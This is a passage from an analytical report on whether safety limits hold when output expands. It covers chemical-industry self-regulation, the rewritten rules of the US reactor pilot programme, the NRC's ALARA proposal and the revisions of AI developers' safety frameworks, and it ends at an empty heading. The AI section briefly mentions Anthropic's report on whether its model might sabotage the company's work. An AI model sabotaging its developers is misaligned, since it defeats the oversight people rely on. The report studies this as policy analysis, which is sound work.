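The same two economists then found nearly the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. These were accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according to the economists' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*.

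The most convincing reason for the difference is who bears the harm. Pollution falls mainly on people outside the company, and much of it is legal. A serious accident can kill the company's own workers, wreck its equipment and stop production. Accidents cost the industry $3bn to $5bn a year, according to the slides. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that one firm's accident also hurt other chemical firms, more so after a major industry crisis and less so after the industry had set up its programme. Members therefore had more reason to press each other on accidents than on pollution.

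Some of the difference may come from the method. The accident study used the pressure firms faced from pollution regulators to explain why they joined, and assumed that this pressure had no effect of its own on accidents. If a company that expected more visits from pollution inspectors also repaired its valves and pipes, the estimated effect of Responsible Care would include improvements that regulators had caused. Serious accidents are also rare, so the 69% reduction is much less precise than it looks. The most reasonable reading is still that the programme did more to reduce accidents than to reduce pollution.

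A government that buys from a hazardous plant has a similar reason to care more about production than about the neighbours. The programme began requiring independent certification of every member in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the more successful schemes rely both on outside checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

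### What averages miss

A single disaster can sharply raise a year's death rate even when injuries become less frequent. In 1942 injuries per hour in American quarries fell by 11%, but the death rate rose by 41%, from 0.44 to 0.62 per million hours. Almost all of the rise came from one disaster at a cement company's quarry in Pennsylvania, which killed 28 employees. Without it, the rate would have been 0.46, according to Adams (1944), in *Quarry Accidents In The United States During The Calendar Year 1942*.

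The reassuring figures for wartime explosives plants have the same weakness. Kossoris estimated that the whole industry had 1,600 disabling injuries in 1944, including 45 deaths or total disabilities. One more explosion that killed 45 people would have doubled the number of deaths and total disabilities but raised total injuries, and therefore the injury rate he praised, by less than 3%.

Even a count of disasters may not reveal a large increase in danger. Suppose 100 plants each have a 1% chance of a catastrophic explosion in a year, for an average of one explosion a year. If a scale-up doubles the risk at each plant, there is still a 40% chance that the next year will bring one explosion or none, and officials could then say that nothing had changed. Ten years of data would make the doubling much easier to see, but many scale-ups are over by then.

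Under-reporting can get worse as demand rises. If the true injury rate rises from 20 to 22 per million hours while the share of injuries that busy supervisors report drops from 90% to 75%, the recorded rate falls from 18 to 16.5. Kossoris suspected that even the very high rate for American dock workers, 88.1 in 1944, was too low. Deaths are harder to hide than cuts and sprains, but the Chinese figures show that officials can manipulate death counts too.

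### The five predictions

The Chinese firms give some support to the prediction that safety limits fail more often when the enforcer also wants the output. Firms closer to government had fewer inspections and more deaths. The Maritime Commission is a counterexample, because it needed ships and helped make shipyards safer. The two cases are compatible if a body that wants output protects workers when their injuries slow production but neglects harms that don't slow it.

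The statistics do not show that self-imposed limits fail before limits set by license. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, did badly on pollution but apparently well on accidents, while American mines broke more government rules when metal prices rose. None of these studies compared the two kinds of limit in one industry as its output grew.

Annual injury tables do not record when a breach began, so they cannot show whether breaches come to light late. The studies also do not measure stop orders. The death ceilings are the nearest equivalent, because they carried personal penalties for failure. Reported deaths fell more where municipal officials also faced those penalties, which is consistent with credible penalties helping limits to hold. This support is only moderate, however, because reported deaths bunch below the ceilings.

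The wartime record shows that output can grow enormously without a lasting rise in the death rate among factory workers. It does not show which safety limits, if any, the plants had relaxed, so it cannot confirm the prediction that some limits can be relaxed without increasing harm. Confirming that would require matching each waiver to the injuries and near misses at the same plant in the years before and after it.

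## Test reactors on a deadline: a relaxation observed as it happens

The US Reactor Pilot Program lets researchers study a relaxation of safety limits while it is happening. Since 2025 the Department of Energy has rewritten its safety requirements for a group of experimental reactors. Several have started up, and nobody yet knows whether the changes made them more dangerous.

### Around the licensing agency

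On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Energy Secretary to approve at least three reactors under a pilot programme. Each was meant to reach criticality, the point at which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th birthday. That left just over 13 months for review, approval and construction. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, said research reactors typically take at least two years from the start of construction, according to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026).

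A company with a commercial design would normally apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence. But when Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department kept the power to authorise its own reactors, which it used for decades for a handful of research and weapons reactors on government land. The pilot programme extends this power to private companies' designs, including some outside the national laboratories. The programme bypasses the NRC's licensing rules, which remain in force but do not govern these reactors, whereas Denmark's 2025 act mainly suspends rules.

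The department offered the companies no money. Its lawyer Seth Cohen told industry executives in June 2025 that the job was to make sure "the government is no longer a barrier". Two months later the department selected 11 projects from 10 companies.

Some of the department's safety requirements are federal regulations, which it can change only after public notice and comment. Others are internal directives called orders, which it can rewrite without consulting anyone. Staff based mainly at Idaho National Laboratory rewrote the orders. The department also wanted to drop some worker-safety standards on respirators and welding, but it had to publish that proposal because those standards are regulations.

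The department must now both meet a presidential deadline and judge whether the reactors are safe. About 30 of its own experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC review the designs. Each company also has a "Concierge Team" that tries to speed its application and whose members report directly to the Energy Secretary. The department says that the team has no authority over the safety reviewers, but a reviewer who delays an approval knows that people who report to the Secretary are watching the application.

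### What the department took out

In January 2026 NPR obtained more than a dozen of the new orders and counted over 750 pages cut, about two-thirds of the original text. Page count is a poor measure of safety because a shorter rule can be just as strict, so the individual changes are more informative.

| Subject | Earlier orders | Rewritten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation doses below the legal limit | Keep them as low as reasonably achievable | Duty removed |
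| Systems whose failure could cause a severe accident | A designated engineer for each | Requirement removed |
| Protecting water supplies from radioactive discharges | Use the "best available technology" | Requirement removed |
| Radioactive discharges into sewers not owned by the government | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Radioactive waste | A 59-page manual | A 25-page order that includes parts of the manual |
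| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One 23-page order |
| Security officers' working hours | Daily and weekly limits | Limits removed |
| Worker's dose that triggers an official accident investigation | Lower | Higher |

The department called the designated engineers an "unnecessary burden" and said it had other ways to ensure safety, which may be true. But replacing "prohibited" with "should be avoided" changes the substance of the rules. Emily Caffrey, a health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, called changes of this kind a loosening of regulation, and Huff agreed.

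Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, expected the new orders to allow less concrete shielding and longer shifts, which would save money and could raise workers' radiation doses. He also worried that companies would follow the looser orders and break laws that still apply, such as the Clean Water Act. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump dismissed him in 2025, doubted that the cuts would save much time, because the earlier orders had included detailed instructions for contractors on how to comply.

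Under the higher threshold for accident investigations, some worker exposures that would once have led to an official investigation no longer will. The programme's record will therefore look cleaner even if nothing changes inside the reactors.

The companies saw the new orders before the public did. The department said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort", but the copies NPR saw had "Approved" on their covers. The department had begun removing the duty to minimise doses by August 2025, months before Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved the change in a memo. The department told NPR that its standards on the subject "have not changed", which is hard to reconcile with the orders.

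NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the department told NPR, in reply to a Freedom of Information Act request, that the orders were on its Idaho office's website. The public could read them about four months before the first reactor started. This disclosure came much sooner than that of Hanford's Green Run, but the department had already shown the orders to the companies and begun using them.

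### Four reactors by the deadline

The Department of Energy says that four reactors reached criticality in time. The dates and sites come from its own fact sheet, *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026).

| Reactor and company | Site | Criticality in 2026 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-0, Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 June | Zero power |
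| Ward 250, Valar Atomics | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah | 18 June | Zero power, then tens of kilowatts of heat |
| Unity, Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | 30 June | No figure in the fact sheet |
| Aalo-X, Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 4 July | Zero power |

Deployable Energy was not one of the ten companies in the pilot programme. It came through Launch Pad, a related scheme that the department set up in March 2026, as Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* notes. Without Deployable Energy, the pilot programme had exactly three reactors, and the third started early on the morning of the deadline, so the department met the president's goal even on a strict count.

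"Zero power" means that the chain reaction sustains itself but releases almost no measurable energy, so the test confirms the physics of the core but not the cooling. Antares built the Mark-0 without any equipment to remove heat or generate electricity, according to Nuclear News (2026). Valar, by contrast, started its Ward 250 reactor with cooling, controls and shielding in place, and the reactor has an initial test rating of 100 kilowatts of heat, according to POWER's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026). By late June it was producing tens of kilowatts, Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reported. A large power station reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat, or 30,000 times Ward 250's rating.

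A fifth reactor, Oklo's Groves in Lockhart, Texas, reached criticality in August and was the first on private land, according to Patel's *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026).

The department did review the designs. A company must submit a safety analysis, which the department approves first in preliminary and then in final form. A separate check then confirms that the reactor is ready to operate. Valar got its preliminary approval in February 2026 and its final approval on 23 April, eight weeks before criticality. Three projects had final approval by May, according to the Department of Energy's *One Year After Executive Orders, U.S. Nuclear Energy Renaissance Is in Full Swing* (2026). These dates show that reviews took place but not how thorough they were. The department exempted the reactors from environmental reviews.

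No accident at any of the five reactors has become public. The department's fact sheet gives no running hours, review findings or incident reports, so outsiders can check little. The danger to neighbours has probably been very small. A reactor at zero power produces almost none of the radioactive waste products that do most of the harm in a severe accident, and this would also be true under the old orders.

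### Three divided by the number of reactor-years

Even a perfect record from these reactors would say little about their safety. Suppose accidents happen at an average rate of r per reactor-year, meaning one reactor running for one year. The chance of seeing no accidents in n reactor-years is

e^(−r × n)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

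e^(−r × n) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 / n, or about 3 / n

This is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound. Four reactors that each run for six months give 2 reactor-years, so the bound is 3 / 2 = 1.5 accidents per reactor-year. At that rate, the group would still have a 5% chance of running for six months without an accident. Their operating record therefore cannot rule out a rate that high, though nobody thinks the reactors are that bad.

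| Accident-free experience | Reactor-years | Upper bound on accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Four reactors for six months | 2 | 1.5 |
| Four reactors for five years | 20 | 0.15 |
| The 96 US power reactors for ten years | 960 | 0.003 |
| Fifty new reactors a year for ten years, all kept running | 2,500 | 0.0012 |

Radiant, another company in the programme, hopes to build about 50 reactors a year. If it built that many for a decade without an accident, the record would still be compatible with one accident per 830 reactor-years. Showing a rate below one accident per 10,000 reactor-years would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident.

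The figure of 1.5 also favours the programme because it pools four different designs. A design judged only on its own six months has a bound of 6 accidents a year. The figure also assumes that the reactors ran continuously, and hours at zero power provide no evidence of how a reactor behaves when its cooling fails at full power.

Confidence in a new reactor therefore has to come from engineering analysis and tests of its parts. Rules about how to do that work, and who is responsible for it, matter more for a new design than for one that has run for decades. The department shortened those rules and hurried the reviews when there was the least operating experience to rely on.

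### What supporters and critics expect

The best argument for the programme is that engineers learn by building things. Breakthrough Journal argues that nuclear developers have too often gone from early designs straight to a full-scale commercial plant, where every unsolved problem appears when it is most expensive to fix. A test reactor exposes those problems earlier. It should also be safer, because a fault in a 100-kilowatt machine in the Utah desert can do far less damage than the same fault in a power station. Some designs also use small balls filled with grains of uranium, a fuel that resists melting better than ordinary fuel.

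Nick Touran of Ocean Atomics, a company outside the programme, told Boise State Public Radio that building small reactors was much better than talking about it "like we did for the last 40 years". The department maintains that it removed only unnecessary rules and that safety has not suffered. It expects the tests to speed up commercial licensing and attract private investment.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the race "essentially an exercise in public relations" and thinks it discards decades of safety lessons. He thinks the test reactors have little to do with a machine that can generate electricity steadily and safely. He also worries about theft, because several of the designs use more highly enriched uranium and the new orders let companies decide much of their own security. Huff objected mainly to the secrecy, because public distrust has held nuclear power back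 before.

Some supporters of nuclear power also disliked the deadline. In a column for Nuclear News (2026), Josh Freed of the think tank Third Way, which favours a fourfold expansion by 2050, dismissed the milestone as "more noise" on a day of fireworks. Breakthrough Journal concedes that the date was partly for show. A deadline chosen for an anniversary is a weak reason to relax a limit, because missing it by six months would have harmed nobody.

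The looser standards would matter much more if they spread beyond small test reactors. By late 2026 the NRC had finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from the Energy Department's reactors when they apply for a commercial licence. Critics feared that this would weaken commercial licensing standards. In response, the NRC added a clause confirming that applicants must still meet all its requirements, and it promised to review every application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. On paper, then, these designs must still meet the NRC's limits before it can license them as power plants.

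The NRC may struggle to keep that promise. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more posts. An overworked reviewer will be tempted to accept an analysis that another department has already approved.

### The duty to stay below the limit

On 1 July 2026 the NRC publicly proposed removing from its regulations the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The Energy Department had already made the same change in private. The NRC's proposal would cover hospitals and universities as well as power plants.

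The limits are 5 rem a year for a worker and 0.1 rem (100 millirem) for a member of the public, or about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray. ALARA applies below those limits. Suppose a repair gives each worker 2 rem, and shielding at a reasonable price would reduce that to 1 rem. Both doses are legal, but under ALARA the plant should buy the shielding. Under the proposal, it could compare the cost with the benefit and let the workers receive 2 rem.

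The NRC estimates that 70 years at 10 millirem a year causes 0.04 fatal cancers per 100 people, and that 70 years at 25 millirem a year causes 0.09, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). That is about 0.05 per 100 people for each rem, so the extra rem raises a worker's chance of a fatal cancer by roughly 1 in 2,000. If 1,000 workers each received one extra rem a year for 20 years, about ten would die of cancer as a result.

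This calculation assumes that risk rises in a straight line from zero dose. The effect of low doses is hard to measure because about 40% of Americans get cancer anyway. Trump's order to the NRC called the straight-line model flawed, but the NRC kept it because it found no alternative ready for use in regulation. Two large ongoing studies of radiation workers have so far supported the model for some cancers.

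| | Current rules | Proposed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's annual limit | 5 rem | 5 rem |
| Going above that limit | Requires an exemption | Up to 10 rem in a year under a planned extension, and no more than 25 rem in five years |
| Public annual limit | 100 millirem | 100 millirem, with variances case by case |
| Target for a plant's radioactive releases | 10 millirem a year | 25 millirem, or a higher figure below 100 if the plant justifies the cost |
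| Below the limits | ALARA | Set actions at set doses, for example training at 100 millirem and individual monitoring at 500 |

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that exposure standards "are not changing", which is true of the main numbers, but a worker could now receive twice the annual limit in one year without the plant needing an exemption. The five-year total would still equal five years at the present limit, so the extension mostly moves doses between years rather than adding to them. In Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Caffrey said she would accept 10 rem occasionally but not every year. Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, objected that the NRC sets no lifetime limit.

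Nieh compared ALARA to a law requiring drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road with a 55 mph limit. He argued that designers of new reactors cannot tell when they have done enough. Many health physicists agree that inspectors and companies have taken the principle too far. It can even backfire, since a worker in a respirator and full protective clothing moves slowly and may suffer heat stress that does more harm than a low dose of radiation. The industry adds that work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive, so plants would have reason to keep doses down even without ALARA.

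Whatever the science of low doses shows, eliminating ALARA could undermine the NRC's reason for not adopting the international limit. The main international body on radiation protection recommends an average of no more than 2 rem a year for workers. The NRC once decided against matching that figure because American workers already received less, according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026). ALARA was presumably one reason they did. Kathryn Higley, president of the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, said the country may need to align with the international figure if ALARA is eliminated.

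The savings look small. The NRC expects industry to save $9.53m a year, which would be less than $100,000 per reactor even if the 96 power reactors received all of it. Amir Bahadori of Kansas State University thought that higher pay for workers who felt less safe could cancel out the savings. The figure may leave out the gain to designers of new reactors, which Nieh emphasises and which is the hardest to estimate.

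Politics clearly influenced the proposal. Trump had ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider ALARA, and the NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* cites competition in artificial intelligence and an energy emergency as reasons for "urgent action". But the NRC kept both main dose limits, although a report from Idaho National Laboratory had recommended raising them. It also accepted comments from anyone until 31 August and held a public meeting that drew more than 550 people. This supports the prediction that limits hold better under a regulator that does not want the output, but only modestly, because the president could put pressure on both bodies.

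The NRC did not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026. The change could take effect early in 2027.

### Stricter rules during an earlier boom

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) introduced ALARA in 1971, during an expansion in which American utilities ordered more than 200 reactors in a decade. Several requirements became stricter, although the AEC's dual mandate might have made a gradual loosening seem likely.

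Part of the pressure came from the courts. In 1971 a citizens' group worried about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a case against the AEC in a federal appeals court. The judges held that a new environmental law required the agency to weigh a reactor's environmental effects itself, even when nobody had objected. The ruling forced the AEC to rewrite its procedures and delayed licences for many months.

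Emergency cooling was the other big dispute. In 1971, after small-scale tests in Idaho raised doubts about whether it would work, the AEC set an interim limit of 2,300°F on the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel during an accident. It then held long public hearings, at which opponents questioned the agency's experts and learned that some of them had doubts too. At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200°F.

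Reactors took longer to build and cost far more as the decade went on, and utilities cancelled many of their orders. The industry blamed the changing rules, which were certainly part of the cause. But demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973 and borrowing became expensive, so it is hard to say how much the stricter limits cost.

Unlike in the pilot programme, private utilities placed the orders during the boom, no president had set a date, and the reactors were thousands of times more powerful. Still, the comparison suggests what it takes to tighten a limit during an expansion. Outsiders succeeded in the 1970s because environmental law gave them grounds to sue and public hearings let them question officials under oath. The pilot reactors are exempt from environmental reviews and need no NRC hearing, so people who live near them can't readily use either route. The dose rule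 is easier to challenge because the NRC has to answer the public comments and defend its reasons in court if anyone sues.

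## What AI developers' safety policies and conduct show

No American agency licenses advanced AI models the way the NRC licenses reactors. Developers write most of the limits themselves and publish them, so anyone can compare a company's promises with later versions and with its conduct. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case. It published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023 and keeps the old versions online, and critics now quote them against the company.

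### How a safety framework works

A safety framework requires a safeguard when a model has a dangerous ability and sets a consequence if the safeguard is missing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, has a capability threshold that a model crosses if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

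Anthropic ran a full evaluation when a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If it could not show that the model was well short of the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it and apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and stop criminals from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Anthropic could provide neither these protections nor an equivalent stopgap, it had to withdraw the model or delete the weights. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

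The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They told the board before going ahead but did not need its approval. The chief executive therefore ruled on the company's safety while also being responsible for its sales, which is a dual mandate inside a single firm.

A scale is enough to check an explosives limit, but a model's dangerous abilities are much harder to measure. Anthropic (2023) therefore built a margin into the first version of its safety policy. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. The company planned to test a model each time effective compute grew fourfold, and to set the warning test to trigger with a sixfold margin of effective compute before the model became dangerous.

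Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning test triggers at 100. A model tested at 99 units passes. The next test comes at 4 × 99 = 396 units, when the model is well past the warning level but about a third short of the danger point. This schedule lets the company catch the model in time, provided the company knows both the warning level and the danger point.

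In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed four lapses in following its safety policy, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). In one, its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and it replaced that figure with informal estimates. In another, it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. The company argued, reasonably, that rushing made the tests worse. These lapses were small and Anthropic reported them itself, but in both cases it brought the rule closer to its practice.

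### The pause pledge from 2023 to 2026

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay the release of new ones, or both, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pledge to pause or delay was perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

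In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic wrote that danger from other companies' models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic gradually changed these terms in later versions.

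| Version | Date | Main changes to the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pledge to pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Safeguards may drop if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define each level's tests before training models at the level below |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
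| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause pledge removed; safety goals and regular risk reports added |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Freedom to pause stated explicitly; more power for an outside trust; threshold for automated research redefined |

Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025. Anthropic explained the change by saying that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from users tricking the model into helping them than from an employee stealing it. That may well be right, but the theory of time inconsistency predicts that a firm will narrow a standard shortly before it has to meet it. The rest of the ASL-3 standard came into force and stayed in force.

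The larger change came on 24 February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that the new version dropped this language. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections, from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. These recommendations now include security strong enough to keep out a hostile state's hackers. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

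In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. In an appendix, it still pledges to delay development if it has a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead, so it applies when a pause would hurt the company least.

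This is an open relaxation of a limit, because Anthropic published the old text, the new text and its reasons. Williams and Freund also stress that the change did not weaken any protection already in place, so the limit Anthropic gave up applied to future models.

Anthropic may have been close to reaching one of those future limits. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a documented case that it had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but added that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold. By then Anthropic had already done much of what the rule would have required, because it had published a report on the danger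 that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

### The argument for dropping it

Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful company sets the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could then be more dangerous than if nobody had paused.

This argument holds only if a pause adds more risk than it removes. A pause removes risk because the careful developer's own model arrives later or better protected, and adds risk because a less careful rival gains ground. If the rival would have moved at the same speed anyway and gained no influence from the pause, the added risk is close to zero and the argument fails. Anthropic's case depends on the added risk being large, but neither it nor anyone else has published a good estimate. The company also concedes that the situation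 "has not yet arisen", so it relaxed the limit based on a forecast.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research institute RAND considers its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national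 security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on the old policy's effect on people inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to stop or slow down, at great cost, so everyone involved had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He said he had felt this pressure but did not think it had led to unreasonable decisions. He also argued that nobody understood future models well enough to choose the right binding commitments. He thought the policy worked best when it set a hard but achievable target. The deadline for ASL-3 had made many departments cooperate on misuse filters they might otherwise have neglected, whereas the next level was so far out of reach that it gave nobody a useful plan.

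His point about distorted judgment is good and applies to any limit where the party that measures the hazard also bears the consequence of the result. But Anthropic could have kept that consequence and given the measurement to someone else, as a plant does when an outside inspector weighs its explosives. The company moved partway toward this in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body it consults about the policy, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

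Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more positive. In their view, a company that could not meet its own standard could either pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and rely on its escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the last option because, with the escape clause, Anthropic would have been tempted to call every extra risk small. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the risk reports, and they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. They add that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

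### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics accuse Anthropic of having gained from a promise it did not keep. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects the evidence. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. People decided whether to work for Anthropic or criticise it partly on that understanding.

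Habryka also called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. In his view, a company can be right to break a promise and still be accountable for having made it. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and credited Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between a pause and a release.

On the texts alone, the critics are right that Anthropic's pledge was stronger in 2023 than the company's later account of it suggests. Its defenders reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and that from October 2024 a footnote let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. This answers only part of the criticism, because the 2023 version had no such footnote and version 3.0 is more permissive than the footnote was. The footnote applied only if a competitor had reached the dangerous level first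 or was about to, and Anthropic had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for action. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross the threshold. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for having let people think it had bound itself.

### Testing the cause

The evidence suggests that Version 3.0 was not a concession to the Pentagon, although it appeared in the same week that the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its use restrictions. Karnofsky said he had been arguing for the change for about a year, and a complete rewrite with a new roadmap and a new kind of report is unlikely to have been done in a few days. Anthropic also refused to yield on the use restrictions, where a company trying to placate the Pentagon would more likely have given way. It may still have wanted to seem less restrictive to Washington in general, and only internal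 drafts and board papers could rule that out.

Competition and federal hostility to regulation are better supported as causes because Anthropic named both. The admission is more believable because it is unflattering to a company that presents itself as unusually careful, although it also makes the decision look forced. The two causes are hard to separate, since a pause would put Anthropic at a disadvantage only because no law required its competitors to pause too.

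The American government did not order Anthropic to train models faster, so this case is weaker evidence about government-ordered expansion than an Army contract for shells would be. But it suggests that a government can weaken a company's self-imposed limit merely by declining to restrict the company's competitors. The published texts don't show whether Anthropic would have honoured the pledge, because it removed the pledge before it had to choose between a long pause and falling behind over any model.

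### Clauses that follow a rival down

Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had replaced its promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) began allowing the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase, according to The Decoder. OpenAI also promised to announce any such change publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

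Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, described the safeguards in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the whole industry. It warned that it might adopt them only if other companies did too. Anthropic adopted a similar policy a year later.

| Policy | What allows weaker safeguards | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
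| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | Consult governments and make the case publicly where possible |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Announce it, keep overall risk from rising and stay stricter than the rival |
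| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar protections | No fixed procedure |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The strictest safeguards are recommendations from the start | Explain the risk in published reports |

OpenAI's clause is the most protective of those triggered by a rival's conduct, because it requires safeguards to stay stricter than the rival's. That minimum is low if the rival's safeguards are weak. Suppose that safeguards can be scored from 0 to 10, that two careful companies both stand at 8, and that a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3. Under a clause like OpenAI's, each careful company could drop to 4 and still be stricter than the rival, so the least careful developer would have set the standard for everyone. The condition that overall risk must not rise should prevent this, but each company judges for itself whether it has met the condition.

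### The White House promises of 2023

The White House secured an earlier set of voluntary commitments from AI companies, beginning in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and letting outsiders report flaws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, scored 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

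The 16 companies scored 53% on average, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 scored zero.

The researchers could score only what was public, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, so a company that scored zero may still protect its weights. But a promise that outsiders cannot check is of little use to the people it is meant to protect. Weight security is also expensive, and outsiders would rarely notice its absence until a theft. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that a company rewarded for fast releases will neglect this kind of care first.

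### The pauses of 2026

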